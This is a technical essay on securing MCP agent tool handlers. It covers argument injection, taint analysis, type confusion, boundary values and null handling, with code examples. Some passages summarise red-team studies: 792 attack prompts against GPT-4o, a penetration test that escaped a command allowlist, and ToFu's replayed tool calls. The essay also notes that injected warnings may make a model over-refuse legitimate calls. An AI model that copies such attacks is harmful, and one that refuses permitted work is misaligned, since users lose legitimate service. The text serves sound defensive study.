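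According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, OX Security's researchers started with GPT Researcher, an application that let users configure their own MCP server. The application ran whatever launch command the user entered, even if the command did not start an MCP server. The researchers traced this behaviour to Anthropic's own MCP code. OX Security says every official implementation, whatever its programming language, passes configuration directly to command execution.

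Anthropic called this expected behaviour. It told OX that it did not consider the issue a valid vulnerability because changing the file requires the user's explicit permission. It later updated its security policy to advise caution with STDIO adapters and to state that developers are responsible for securing their code.

OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* calls the behaviour an architectural decision rather than a traditional coding error, and estimates that it exposes up to 200,000 servers. It argues that tens of thousands of developers, most of them not security engineers, cannot each be expected to find and contain the risk. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post critical of Anthropic, lists the changes OX wanted: launch commands taken only from a manifest, high-risk programs blocked by default, an explicit opt-in for dynamic arguments, and signed manifests in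 marketplaces.

ARMO, another security vendor, accepts the research but objects to singling out MCP. Code editors, package managers and Git have long run commands from a project's configuration files.

The launch command is supposed to be a command, so no program misreads it and this is not strictly argument injection. The risk depends on who supplies the command. Anthropic's reasoning is sound for a developer who edits a configuration file on her own laptop, where she could run the same command anyway. It does not work for a web application that accepts launch commands from strangers, because the person who gives permission may be the attacker and the computer belongs to someone else. OX is right that libraries with safer defaults would prevent many such mistakes. In the meantime, an application can let users choose a server by name from a list and keep the corresponding commands in its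 own code.

### Source, sink and taint

Security researchers trace such flaws from a *source*, the place where untrusted data enters a program, to a sink. Data from a source is *tainted*, and it stays tainted when the program copies it or joins it to other text. Taint analysis follows the data through the code and reports any path from source to sink without a suitable check.

In the faulty Git handler, a single line passed `target` from the tool call to `repo.git.diff`, which ran Git with it. In the Doris case, `db_name` was concatenated into a string that went to the database, and the validator was on a neighbouring code path.

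A check removes the taint only for a particular sink. Quoting a value makes it safe for the shell, but it may still begin with a hyphen when Git receives it. If the Git handler had quoted `target` for a shell, an analysis tool that accepts any cleaning function would have missed the flaw. MITRE rates automated source code analysis as highly effective against argument injection but warns that complete accuracy and coverage are not feasible.

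Agents make taint analysis harder because a language model turns the user's words into a tool call, and no line of code shows which words produced which argument. The simple solution is to start the analysis at the handler and treat every tool argument as tainted. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported similar advice to treat all MCP tool arguments as untrusted input after the Git flaws became public.

The breakdown of published flaws supports starting there. Of the 53 vulnerabilities Shi and colleagues collected, 27 were command injection, 9 were path traversal (file paths that lead outside the intended directory) and only 2 were SQL injection. Tool invocation triggered 40 of the 53. Repairs changed an average of 204 lines of code, but a few large rewrites may have inflated that figure, and the repair of `git_diff` needed only two checks. Of the 41 repairs the researchers examined, 4 left the flaw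 exploitable.

Shi and colleagues cite two earlier studies of other agent software, both of which showed that text generated by a model can trigger the same kind of vulnerable path in ordinary code. LLMSmith (2024) dealt with remote code execution in applications that integrate language models, and AgentFuzz (2025) automatically detects taint-style vulnerabilities in agents.

### Warnings in the tool description

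Shi and colleagues also tried a different approach, which leaves the handler alone and changes what the model reads. Their system, SpellSmith, is for servers whose code is unavailable, hard to audit or undesirable to change. It works in three steps:

1. It reads a tool's name, description and schema and estimates what could go wrong, for example that a `path` parameter might lead outside a directory.
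2. It rewrites the description to state the sensitive operation, the parameters that may carry untrusted input, the likely weaknesses and the requests that the model should refuse.
3. Before a call runs, it asks the model to reconsider whether the call fits the user's request and whether any argument looks dangerous.

The researchers tested this with 792 attack prompts based on the published flaws, covering 130 tools on 45 servers. They used one model, GPT-4o. The table shows the percentage of attack attempts that succeeded:

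| Addition to the tool description | Without the reflection step | With the reflection step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.61 | 2.19 |
| General warning about taint-style flaws | 21.63 | 0.67 |
| Warning about the wrong flaw | 9.89 | 0.17 |
| Warning matched to the tool | 6.69 | 0.04 |

With the full system, at least one attempt succeeded in only one of 792 cases (0.13 per cent). The reflection step contributed more to this large improvement than the descriptions did. On its own, it reduced successful attempts to 2.19 per cent, whereas the best description alone reduced them to 6.69 per cent. Oddly, a warning about the wrong flaw worked better than a correct but general one. Perhaps any specific warning, accurate or not, makes the model more reluctant to call the tool.

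If so, the model may also refuse legitimate requests. The study does not report how often the protected agent completed harmless tasks, and an agent that refused every call would get a perfect score on this benchmark. The researchers also say SpellSmith outperforms code-level mitigations, but they report no experiment comparing the two on the same attacks. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models could do better or worse.

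A security-aware description is a reasonable stopgap when a developer cannot change the server, and it takes little effort to add. If she can change the server, the description should not be the only protection, because an attacker can rephrase a failed request and try again. A handler that rejects values with a leading hyphen does so regardless of how the request is worded.

### Remedies at the sink

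The oldest of the lasting remedies is the *parameterised query*. The handler writes the query with a placeholder where the value belongs and supplies the value separately:

```python
# The address becomes part of the query text
db.execute(f"SELECT * FROM refunds WHERE email = '{email}'")

# The address stays separate from the query text
db.execute("SELECT * FROM refunds WHERE email = %s", (email,))
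```

The address o'brien@example.com is valid and contains an apostrophe. In the first version, the apostrophe ends the text early and the query fails, or does something worse if an attacker chose what comes after it. In the second, the database software treats the whole address as a value. Placeholders generally work only for values, not for table or database names, so the Doris developers could not simply have used one for `db_name`. They could have checked the name against the databases the user was allowed to query.

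For programs that the handler starts, the usual advice is to pass an *argument list*, with the program's name and each argument as separate items, rather than a single line of text for a shell. MITRE rates this measure as highly effective. It prevents a semicolon from starting a second command and a space from splitting a value in two, but it leaves a leading hyphen in place, so the program can still read the value as an option. *end of options* (2026), a blog post about Git and package managers, describes a 2019 flaw in Docker's build command, which used an argument list and no shell. Git still read part of a web address as an option. The handler in mcp-server-git had the same weakness.

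An *end-of-options marker* deals with the hyphen. Most Unix programs treat everything after a bare `--` as data, so `rm -- -f` deletes a file called `-f`. Git is an awkward exception, because many of its commands already used `--` to separate revisions from file paths. It therefore has a second marker, and a safe command needs both:

```
git log --end-of-options "$rev" -- "$path"
```

Git introduced the second marker in version 2.24.0 in November 2019, but `git rev-parse` did not accept it until 2.30.0, and `git checkout` and `git reset` did not until 2.43.1 in February 2024. A tool that has to run with older versions can instead reject values that start with a hyphen. Composer, a package manager for PHP, did this in 2022, although its advisory described the marker as the correct fix.

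The marker is also easy to forget, because code without it works until a value begins with a hyphen. *end of options* examined 19 package managers and found that 17 start Git by default. Only one of these, Go's, used the second marker, and its developers added it in January 2026 to fix a reported vulnerability. Most of the other guards were also added after someone reported a flaw.

A developer can avoid the command line by using a library that performs the operation inside the program. Because there is no argument list, a value that starts with a hyphen can't be read as a command-line option. However, the library's maintainers have to keep up with Git's own security fixes, and they sometimes fall behind.

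Finally, a handler can compare a value with a *list of allowed values*. This works best with a short, exact list, such as the databases a user may query or the MCP servers an application may launch. Checking that a revision exists applies the same idea to a list that changes over time.

Lists of allowed programs are much weaker. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a coding assistant that could run only approved commands. Its developers had also banned certain options and output redirection. But two approved commands had lesser-known features that could start other programs, and the testers used them to take control of the machine. A tool that accepts a revision and runs one fixed command lets a model do far less than a tool that accepts a command and tries to recognise the bad ones.

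The shop cannot list every email address in advance, and rejecting addresses that start with a hyphen would turn away the rare customer who has one. It would do better to send receipts through a mail library that does not start a command-line program.

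## Type confusion: values read as a different kind of thing

A mail library does not read an address as a command-line option, but the handler can still pass it something other than one address. If a customer wants the receipt sent to both home and work, the model might put a list of two addresses in the `email` argument. The result depends on how each program that handles the value treats a list in place of text. This is *type confusion* in the loose sense that matters for agents, where programs treat the same value as different kinds of thing even though it contains no injected syntax.

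### An older, narrower meaning

Security researchers first used "type confusion" for a memory error. MITRE's *CWE-843* defines it as creating a resource, such as a variable, with one type and later accessing it with an incompatible type. In one of its examples, a C program uses the same piece of memory for either the location of a name or a numeric ID. The program stores the location of the text "Hello World", then overwrites it with an ID one higher than that location. When it prints the name, it treats the ID as a location and prints "ello World". An attacker who controlled the ID could make the program read or write elsewhere in memory, and perhaps run code.

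This is rare in a Python or JavaScript handler, because the language controls access to memory. Two other entries in the catalogue are closer to what goes wrong in agents. MITRE's *CWE-704* covers incorrect conversion from one type to another. For example, if a function reads -1 and returns it as an unsigned 32-bit number, the result is 4,294,967,295. A handler that turns the text "false" into true has the same problem. *CWE-1287* covers programs that expect input of a certain type and fail to check for it, such as a handler that accepts a list as an email address.

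The categories overlap, since CWE-843 also mentions PHP programs that receive an array where they expected a single value. According to MITRE, type confusion outside C and C++ has very few public reports and is probably under-studied. Many programs rely on loose typing, so a reviewer has to find out whether a conversion was intentional before calling it a flaw. A developer who searches advisories for "type confusion" will therefore find mostly memory bugs, with little about tool calls.

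### Three levels of type

The *JSON type* is the kind of value written in the tool call. *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (Bray, 2017), the internet standard RFC 8259, allows six kinds: strings, numbers, booleans, null, objects (sets of named values) and arrays (lists). The *language type* is the type the parser gives the value in the handler's programming language. The *semantic type* is what the value stands for in the shop, such as an email address, an order number or a sum in cents.

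| Argument | JSON type | Type in Python | Semantic type |
|---|---|---|---|
| `order_id`: `"1187"` | string | `str` | order number |
| `email`: `"ana@example.com"` | string | `str` | email address |
| `amount`: `42` | number | `int` | sum in US dollars |
| `amount`: `42.5` | number | `float` | sum in US dollars |

JSON has only one number type, but Python's parser turns a number with a decimal point into a `float` and one without into an `int`, so the type of `amount` can change from one refund to the next. JavaScript normally uses the same type for both. Current versions of JSON Schema count 5.0 as an integer, so a quantity of 5.0 can satisfy the schema and still cause an error in a Python function that needs an `int`.

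JSON has no type for dates, money or addresses. In the shop's declaration, the semantic type of `order_id` appears only in the parameter's name and description, which the model reads but the parser ignores. Stricter programming languages help only partly. Java won't let a program put a list into a text variable, but it will accept an item's catalogue number where an order number belongs. MITRE notes that this weakness can occur in any language when an application infers its own types. Its example is the word "boat" in a field for colours, which is valid text but not a colour.

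Type confusion at the semantic level can be as serious as type confusion in memory. One tool for managing language models accepted a digest, a fixed-format fingerprint of a file, from a model registry without checking its format. A hostile registry could instead send a file path that led outside the intended directory. MITRE lists this flaw, nicknamed Probllama, under CWE-1287.

### The text "5" and the text "false"

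Suppose a customer orders five mugs at 3 dollars each, and the model writes the quantity as the text "5". In Python, multiplying text by a whole number repeats it, so `"5" * 3` gives "555". The numeric database column for the total converts this text to 555, and the customer owes 555 dollars instead of 15. JavaScript converts the text to a number before multiplying and gets 15, but its plus sign joins text, so `"5" + 3` gives "53". Python raises an error for that addition, which is the best of the four outcomes because the handler stops before anyone receives a bill.

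Booleans are worse because there is no odd-looking number to notice. If `update_order` had a `cancel` parameter, a customer might write "don't cancel it, just make it three mugs", and the model might send `"cancel": "false"`, with quotation marks around `false`. Python and JavaScript treat any non-empty text as true in a condition, so the line `if cancel:` would cancel the order.

Developers usually leave type checks to a validation library, commonly Pydantic in Python and Zod in TypeScript and JavaScript. Both can coerce a value as well as check it. Pydantic's *Strict Mode* explains that the library coerces values by default, in lax mode, and raises an error in strict mode. This setting is in the handler's own code and is separate from a model provider's strict mode. Zod's ordinary types instead reject a mismatch by default. To convert a value, a developer has to use `z.coerce`, which applies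 JavaScript's built-in conversion functions, as Zod's *Defining schemas* describes.

The table applies these rules, which Pydantic's *Conversion Table* lists type by type, to some arguments that a model might write:

| JSON argument | Declared type | Pydantic, lax | Pydantic, strict | Zod | Zod with `z.coerce` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `"42"` | integer | 42 | error | error | 42 |
| `5.0` | integer | 5 | error | 5 | 5 |
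| `true` | integer | 1 | error | error | 1 |
| `"false"` | boolean | false | error | error | **true** |
| `1187` | text | error | error | error | "1187" |
| `["1187"]` | text | error | error | error | "1187" |

When both libraries coerce the text "false" to a boolean, they give opposite results, and Zod's is true. This surprises developers despite a warning in Zod's documentation. In the GitHub discussion *coerce.boolean incorrect*, one user calls the behaviour wrong and another blames JavaScript's specification. The behaviour is useless for a tool argument. Zod has since added `z.stringbool()`, which reads "false", "no", "off" and "disabled" as false and rejects unrecognised words.

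The third row happens because Python counts booleans as integers. A handwritten check that `quantity` is an `int` therefore accepts `true`, and the shop sends one mug. Pydantic's strict mode explicitly forbids passing a boolean as an integer.

Lax conversion to dates can produce larger errors. A model supplying a delivery time on 9 October 2026 might write the number 20261009. Pydantic reads a number in a `datetime` field as seconds or milliseconds since the start of 1970, so it would read this one as shortly after noon on 23 August 1970. A `date` field would reject the same number, but only because it does not fall exactly on midnight.

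Pydantic's strict mode also accepts text for some fields that aren't text. A field of type `Decimal`, Python's exact type for decimal numbers and a sensible choice for money, accepts the text "42" from JSON. Date fields accept text if Pydantic parses the JSON itself, but reject it if the application has already parsed the JSON and passes Pydantic a Python object. This difference could easily catch out a shop that switches providers, since OpenAI delivers arguments as JSON text and Anthropic delivers them as an object.

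### Large integers and lost digits

JSON's grammar allows a number of any length, but the standard lets each parser limit the range and precision it accepts. Many programs store numbers in a 64-bit floating-point format with 53 bits of precision. As Bray notes, such programs agree exactly on whole numbers only between -(2^53 - 1) and 2^53 - 1, which is 9,007,199,254,740,991. Outside that range, some whole numbers have no exact representation, so the parser rounds them to a nearby value. For example, JavaScript reads 9007199254740993 as 9007199254740992.

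Refund amounts won't reach nine quadrillion dollars, but order numbers and tracking numbers can have sixteen digits or more. If `order_id` were a number, a Python program would keep every digit of 9007199254740993, while a JavaScript program would round it to 9007199254740992 and refund the wrong order without reporting an error. Zod's `z.int()` rejects whole numbers outside JavaScript's safe integer range, which doesn't recover the lost digits but does produce an error.

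The shop's declaration avoids the problem by making `order_id` a string, which loses nothing because nobody needs to do arithmetic on order numbers. A string also preserves leading zeros, which JSON forbids in numbers. The item code 00417 would have to be written as 417 in a JSON number, and a lax conversion of the string "00417" to an integer also drops the zeros. This matters if the shop also sells an item 417.

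Declaring a parameter as a string does not always keep its value intact. In *Parameter Type Coercion Ignores str Type Annotations* on GitHub, a user of FastMCP, a Python framework for MCP servers, reports that long identifiers reached a handler as different text. One that began with 58aa9efd arrived as "58". Another began with 3400e37e and arrived as "3.4e+40", since 3400e37 means 3,400 times ten to the 37th power. The user suspects that FastMCP converts text that looks like a number and then converts it back. However, Python's ordinary conversion would reject both full identifiers, so another program in the chain may have altered them. In either case, the handler received a string, as declared, so a check of the language type would have passed.

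Different identifiers that look like numbers can also compare as equal. CWE-843 includes the example of a PHP application whose login check failed for some passwords because PHP could interpret their hashes as numbers. PHP's loose comparison reads a hash made of 0 followed by the letter e and more digits as zero times a power of ten, so it treats any two such hashes as equal.

### A value that is not a number

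Floating-point formats include a special value called NaN, short for "not a number". It is the result of a calculation with no answer, or of a failed conversion. In JavaScript, for example, `Number("42 dollars")` is NaN. A comparison with NaN, such as "greater than" or "less than", is always false, which defeats an obvious way of writing a limit:

```python
if amount > limit:
    raise ValueError("refund exceeds the limit")
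```

If `amount` is NaN, the condition is false and the refund continues. The test works once it describes the amounts that the shop allows instead of those it forbids:

```python
if not (0 < amount <= limit):
    raise ValueError("refund is outside the allowed range")
```

NaN fails both comparisons, so the check with `not` rejects it. This is a small example of the strategy MITRE calls "accept known good", in which a program accepts only input that meets a specification.

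The JSON standard does not permit NaN, but it lets parsers accept extensions, and Python's standard parser accepts NaN by default. Zod's `z.number()` rejects it. Pydantic's table excludes NaN for integers but not for floats, so a developer who uses a float for money should test for it. A payment provider will probably refuse a refund of NaN dollars, but the shop's own database may still store it. PostgreSQL, for example, can store NaN in a numeric column, and the sum of that day's refunds is then also NaN.

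### A list or an object instead of one string

The customer who wanted the receipt at two addresses presents a different problem. If a JavaScript handler converts the list to text with `z.coerce.string()`, the result is both addresses joined by a comma. Email headers use commas to separate recipients, so the mail library may well send the receipt to both. The customer wanted this, but it means that a parameter the shop expects to hold one address can hold any number of them.

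Some checks also change their meaning when they receive a list. Python's `len` counts the characters in a string but the elements in a list, so a check that an order number has a length of four would accept both "1187" and a list of four orders. MITRE gives a PHP example where a caller passes an array to a script that adds 5 to its input, and the script stops with a fatal error. As with the refused addition in Python, stopping is annoying but safer than carrying on.

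An object can do more damage because some database libraries treat it as a set of search conditions. MongoDB, for instance, accepts either a plain value to match or an object with operators such as "greater than". If a handler passes `order_id` to such a query without checking that it is a string, the query could match many orders instead of one. This type confusion is also an injection, and requiring a string prevents both. MITRE's examples for CWE-1287 include a similar case, an SQL injection through an ID that was supposed to be numeric.

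### One identifier in place of another

A customer reads the catalogue number off a mug's label and writes "refund the mug, it's number 2040", and the model puts "2040" into `order_id`. The JSON type and the language type are correct, but the semantic type is wrong, and order 2040 may well exist.

The shop can make order numbers and item numbers look different, for example with the prefixes in `ORD-1187` and `ITM-2040`, so that the handler can reject one in the other's place. In a language that supports it, the developer can also define a separate type for each, and the compiler will reject her code if it mixes them up. These types protect only the code that runs after the model's text has been converted to one of them. The handler still has to determine whether the text is an order number, and without a prefix the best evidence is a lookup that also compares the item or the date with what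 the customer said.

Ready-made format checks rule out some values of the wrong semantic type, but not all. Zod's payment card check requires 12 to 19 digits and a valid checksum. The checksum catches typing errors, but about one in ten random numbers of that length passes, so an occasional tracking number will pass as a card number. Zod's check for international bank account numbers also verifies a checksum, but does not consult the registry of countries or enforce the number length each country uses. Its default email check is fairly strict, roughly equivalent to Gmail's rules, but it allows a hyphen as the first character, so it does not rule out the argument injection described earlier.

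### Whether to coerce or reject

Developers of agent software disagree about what to do with an argument such as "42" where the tool declares a number. In *Consider type coercion for tool arguments*, a GitHub proposal for MCP's software libraries, domdomegg points out that models occasionally send numbers as text, which causes Zod to reject an otherwise valid request. One server's maintainers had already added a workaround but felt that the server was the wrong place for it. domdomegg proposes converting such values once, in the shared library. *tool-arg-coerce*, a small Rust library documented on Docs.rs, has the same aim. It converts "42" to 42 and "true" to the boolean true, and it unwraps a one-element list when the schema specifies text.

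tianpan.co's *Be Strict in What Your Tools Accept* (2026) takes the opposite view. The rate of rejected arguments can jump when a provider quietly updates a model or when a new tool's description confuses it. A handler that coerces everything never registers the change, which the post compares to "unplugging the smoke detector". It recommends rejecting the value with an error that names the field, the rule it broke and the value received, so that the model can correct itself.

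When a call is rejected, the model has to read the error and write the call again. *Extend input coercion for unambiguous LLM value shapes*, a proposal for the web publishing system Drupal, gives this as the reason for converting some values instead. It lists forms that appear in real traffic, such as an object written as JSON text, and converts them only when there is a single possible reading. Ambiguous values go on to validation, which rejects them with an explanation.

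Drupal's rule seems the best of these. To keep some of the strict approach's visibility, the handler should also count its conversions so that a sudden increase can be noticed. In the shop, "5" is clear as a quantity, but "1,250" can mean 1250 or 1.25 depending on the country, so it should produce an error. The text "false" is also clear, but the developer has to choose a conversion that turns it into the boolean false. For the refund amount, where a mistake costs money, accepting only a JSON number is reasonable, since a second attempt adds only a second. The choice will affect few calls if the shop uses a good model, since wrong types were the rarest argument errors in the measurements by Yu and colleagues.

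### When the check and the sink use different readings

Type confusion does most harm when it passes through a check. The check judges one reading of the value, and the sink acts on another. Here is a refund handler in JavaScript that reads its limit from an environment variable, a setting outside the program:

```js
const limit = process.env.REFUND_LIMIT;  // the text "50"
if (amount > limit) throw new Error("refund exceeds the limit");
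await pay(Number(amount));
```

Environment variables are always text, so the refund limit is the string "50". If the model sends the number 420, JavaScript converts the limit to a number before comparing them, and the code correctly refuses the refund. If the model sends the string "420", JavaScript compares the two strings character by character, as in a dictionary. Because 4 comes before 5, "420" is not greater than "50". The next line converts the amount to a number and pays 420 dollars.

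A developer who tests this handler only with numbers will find nothing wrong. She would have to send the amount as text, and even then some values happen to give the right answer. The text "9" would reveal the problem, because the handler wrongly refuses a 9-dollar refund as too large.

The repair is to settle the type of every value at the start and to use only the converted value from then on:

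```js
const limit = z.coerce.number().parse(process.env.REFUND_LIMIT);
const refund = z.number().parse(amount);
if (!(refund > 0 && refund <= limit)) throw new Error("refund not allowed");
await pay(refund);
```

Coercion is right for the limit because an environment variable is always text. Zod also catches a missing limit, which a plain `Number()` would turn into NaN. Under the original comparison, no refund would exceed NaN.

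The check and the sink are often in different programs. A gateway might check each call against the shop's rules and then forward the JSON to a server in another language, which parses it again. Any of the differences above, from a rounded order number to a coerced boolean, can then make the server use a different value from the one the gateway checked. Repeated names in a JSON object can also cause trouble. The standard says only that names should be unique, and Bray calls the behaviour of programs that receive a repeated name unpredictable. Many keep the last value, some report an error, and others return every copy. *Oops!... I Parsed It Again* (Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz, 2026) reports that, of 22 type-handling inputs accepted by at least one of two official MCP software libraries, the other rejected 21. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz chose the inputs to expose differences, so the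 figure is not an estimate for ordinary calls.

If the gateway forwards the values it checked instead of the original text, the server at least starts from the same interpretation. Both programs should also reject unexpected input rather than repair it in their own way.

### A valid address that belongs to someone else

Ana is logged in and asks for a refund on her own order, but the `email` argument contains ben@example.com. The address is well formed and Ben's mailbox exists, but the shop wanted Ana's address. This mismatch resembles a type error at the semantic level.

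However, the model, the handler and the mail library all correctly treat the value as an email address. Ben's address would be the right one if Ben were logged in and had placed the order, whereas 2040, the catalogue number in the order field, is not the mug's order number no matter who is asking. The fault is in how the address relates to the person making the request, so inspecting the address alone cannot reveal it.

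Some teams define a narrower type, "address of the current customer", so that Ben's address does have the wrong type. Only one function can produce a value of this type, and that function compares the address with the customer's account. This is a good technique, because the rest of the program cannot use an unchecked address by accident. But the comparison needs the login session, which appears nowhere in the argument. The new type only records that the ownership check was done, so the program still needs that check. A developer who treats this as a type problem may spend her time tightening an email pattern that Ben's address will always match.

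## Boundary conditions: negative numbers, zero, null and excess

A refund of -50 dollars is a number in the tool call, the handler and the database, so every program reads it correctly. Ana may also be entitled to a refund on her own order. But the developer didn't consider negative amounts when she wrote the check. Software testers have a standard method for finding values like this, and it requires little more than a clear statement of what the tool should accept.

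### Equivalence classes and their edges

Testers can't try every amount, so they group the inputs that a program should treat alike. Such a group is called an *equivalence class*, or an equivalence partition in *Certified Tester Foundation Level* (2024), the syllabus of ISTQB, an international body that certifies software testers. If one value in a class exposes a defect, the others should too, so in theory one test per class is enough.

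*Boundary-value analysis* adds tests at the edges of each class. It works only for ordered values, such as amounts. ISTQB recommends it because developers make more errors at the edges, where they set a limit slightly too high or too low, or leave it out.

Suppose that order 1187 cost 42 dollars and the shop has refunded nothing so far. Hamburg and Roman (2025), in *Boundary Value Analysis According to the ISTQB® Foundation Level Syllabus*, advise testers to choose a level of precision before they look for edges. For a refund in dollars, the natural choice is one cent:

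| Class | Amounts | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| Too small | 0.00 and below | 0.00 |
| Allowed | 0.01 to 42.00 | 0.01 and 42.00 |
| Too large | 42.01 and above | 42.01 |

The two-value version of the method tests each edge and its nearest neighbour in the next class, here 0.00, 0.01, 42.00 and 42.01. The three-value version tests the neighbours on both sides of each edge, which adds -0.01, 0.02, 41.99 and 42.02. If the handler has `amount < 42` instead of `amount <= 42`, a test with $20.00 will pass but a test with $42.00 will fail.

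To compare the two versions, Hamburg and Roman take a login name that must have 6 to 15 characters and list ten wrong ways to write the check for the minimum. Names of 5 and 6 characters expose eight of these errors, and names of 4 and 7 expose the other two. But the two-value tests for this field also include an empty name and a name of 15 characters, which would catch those two. The shop can reasonably start with two values per edge.

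Researchers disagree about how well the method works. According to *Boundary Value Exploration for Software Analysis* (2020), early studies cast doubt on whether it beat random inputs, while later ones found that it could detect more faults. *Automated Black-Box Boundary Value Detection* (2022) finds no clear picture in the studies and points to a more basic weakness, that testers have no objective way to identify the classes. A tester who thinks of a refund as a positive number will define only two classes, "allowed" and "too large", and will never test zero, which the code also fails to handle.

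### Checks on one side only

Two entries in MITRE's catalogue describe the resulting flaws. *CWE-1284* covers programs that receive a quantity, such as a size, a price or a number of operations, and don't properly check it. *CWE-839* covers the special case where a program checks the maximum but not the minimum. This typically happens when a developer expects a value to be positive but stores it in a type that also allows negative numbers.

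MITRE gives the example of a bank account with a withdrawal limit of 350. The code checks only that the amount is below the limit, so a withdrawal of -100 passes and adds 100 to the balance. The repaired version also requires an amount above zero. It still accepts only amounts below 350, so it refuses a withdrawal of exactly the maximum, an error that a single boundary test would find.

PortSwigger's *Examples of business logic vulnerabilities*, a guide from a maker of web security testing tools, treats such mistakes as flaws in *business logic*. These are the rules that decide which technically valid inputs make sense for the business. In its example, a transfer of -1,000 dollars passes the check that the amount does not exceed the sender's balance, and the money may then move from the recipient to the sender. Developers and testers easily miss this because the web form may block negative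 numbers before they reach the server.

When a shop connects an agent to the function behind a form, the form's limits on input values don't carry over.

### Negative quantities

Suppose a cart contains one coffee machine at 100 dollars and -3 mugs at 30 dollars each. The total is:

1 × 100 + (-3) × 30 = 100 - 90 = 10 dollars

If an order contains one 100-dollar coffee machine and minus three 30-dollar mugs, the customer gets the machine for 10 dollars. The total is positive, so the payment provider has no reason to refuse it, and a check on the total alone would pass. If the handler subtracts each quantity from the stock, it also adds three mugs that nobody returned. PortSwigger's *Lab*, a practice shop for security testers, has this flaw in its cart.

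An honest customer could cause it too. If she writes "take three mugs off my order", the model must interpret `quantity` in `update_order` as either the new number of mugs or the change. If it chooses the change, it may well write -3. If the handler stores that as the new number, the result is the cart above. The parameter's description should define the quantity as the new total, and the handler should check every line of the order before it calculates anything.

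The order of these steps matters because arithmetic can hide a bad value. MITRE describes a game that lets a user choose the height and width of a board, each up to 100 squares. The code rejects values above 100 but accepts negative ones, so a board of -1,000 by -1,000 passes both checks. The product is a million squares, a hundred times the intended maximum.

A negative quantity can reach the handler without the model judging it, even though a good model would probably question a request for minus three mugs. *ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026) showed that a user can supply the text of a tool call and have the model repeat it. All six agent frameworks in the experiment treated the repeated text as a real call and ran it with the user's arguments.

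Ananto and colleagues also tested 3,405 tools from 273 MCP servers against the tools' own descriptions and verified flaws in 343 of them, about one in ten. The examples they name involve file paths, commands, logs and leaked data, so the result is evidence that handlers often fail to enforce their documentation, but it doesn't measure how often range checks fail.

### A refund of minus 50 dollars

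Here is a refund handler with a check on one side only:

```python
if amount > order.total:
    raise ValueError("refund exceeds the order total")
record_refund(order, amount)
payments.refund(order, amount)
```

For order 1187, the total is 42. Since -50 is less than 42, the handler writes a row of -50 into the refunds table and passes the amount to the payment provider. The state of the books then depends on how the provider responds:

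| State | Customer has paid, net | Refunds in the books | Left to refund, by the books |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the purchase | 42 | 0 | 42 |
| Provider charges the customer 50 | 92 | -50 | 92 |
| Provider refuses, but the row stays | 42 | -50 | 92 |

If the provider charges the customer, she pays 92 dollars for a 42-dollar order and will complain. If the provider refuses the payment but the row stays in the table, the books show 50 dollars that the shop never received.

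That error can lose the shop money if the handler also tries to prevent double refunds by subtracting earlier refunds from the order total before it allows a new one. This check works if every earlier refund is positive. With an earlier refund of -50 dollars, it calculates 42 - (-50) = 92 and allows a refund of 92 dollars on an order that cost 42, so the shop loses 50 dollars.

Checking both bounds with `0 < amount <= order.total` fixes this and rejects NaN. The handler should also mark the row as failed when the provider refuses the payment, so the books contain only refunds that took place.

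### Zero

Zero is harder to judge than a negative number because it is often a sensible value. The shop could let a quantity of zero in `update_order` remove an item, but a separate removal tool is clearer because the log then shows that the call was meant to remove the item. `update_order` can then require a quantity of at least 1.

A refund of zero dollars looks harmless. But suppose the shop wants a full refund to be the default when the customer doesn't mention an amount, and the developer writes:

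```python
amount = amount or order.total
```

Python's `or` returns the second value if the first counts as false, as zero does. If the default is 42 dollars, a refund of 0 therefore becomes a refund of 42 dollars. JavaScript's `||` behaves the same way. The developer should test for a missing value with `if amount is None`, and then reject zero as out of range.

Zero also causes trouble when the handler divides by it, for example to spread a refund over the number of items in an order. ISTQB uses division by zero to show that a test suite can run every line of a program and still miss a defect, because the division fails only when the divisor is zero.

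A price calculation can reach zero from an ordinary-looking input. In one of MITRE's examples, a shopping cart accepts any discount percentage from the user. At 100 per cent the price is zero, and above 100 it is negative. The repaired code allows only discounts of 0, 10, 20 and 50 per cent and checks that the final price is above zero. As MITRE concedes, a customer can still choose the 50 per cent discount, because a range check cannot test whether the customer is allowed to choose the value.

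### Null, empty and missing values

JSON uses `null` to mean "no value". It is easy to confuse with a missing field, an empty string, or the text "null", which a model might write when the schema requires a string and the model has no value to supply.

Suppose the shop has a third tool for its support staff, `search_orders(customer)`. The developer made the parameter optional so that staff could also list every order:

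```python
def search_orders(customer=None):
    if customer:
        return db.execute(
            "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = %s", (customer,))
    return db.execute("SELECT * FROM orders")
```

Later the shop gives the same tool to the agent that talks to customers. These are the results of four calls in which the model doesn't supply a real name:

| `customer` in the tool call | Value in Python | Result |
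|---|---|---|
| Field missing | `None`, the default | Every order |
| `null` | `None` | Every order |
| `""` | Empty string | Every order |
| `"null"` | Text of four letters | Probably no orders |

Python treats both `None` and an empty string as false, so the handler skips the query with the filter and runs the one without it. Parameterising the query doesn't prevent this, because there is no injected syntax to stop.

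A schema that declares `customer` as a required string rejects a missing field or `null`, but it accepts an empty string unless it also sets a minimum length. Some schemas have to allow `null`. OpenAI's strict mode, for instance, requires the model to supply every parameter, so developers declare an optional string as "string or null", and `null` becomes a routine value.

PortSwigger advises testers to remove each parameter, one at a time, because its presence or absence may determine which code runs. It also suggests deleting the parameter's name as well as its value, since servers typically handle the two cases differently. For a tool call, this means testing `null` and a missing field separately.

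SQL marks a missing value as NULL and uses *three-valued logic*, in which a condition can be true, false or unknown. An ordinary comparison with NULL is always unknown, even `NULL = NULL`, and a search returns only the rows for which its condition is true. If the handler above always ran its first query, a null customer would therefore match no orders, which is a much safer failure.

Developers often lose this protection when they put an optional filter into a single query:

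```sql
SELECT * FROM orders
WHERE (%s IS NULL OR customer = %s)
```

`IS NULL` always evaluates to true or false, never unknown. When the handler fills both placeholders with a null customer, the `IS NULL` test on the left of the `OR` is true for every row, and the comparison on the right is unknown. True OR unknown is true, so the query returns the whole table.

A rule on a database column handles the unknown result the opposite way. `CHECK (amount > 0)` rejects a row only if the condition is false. A NULL amount makes the condition unknown, so the database stores the row. The developer has to add `NOT NULL` to the column to reject such rows.

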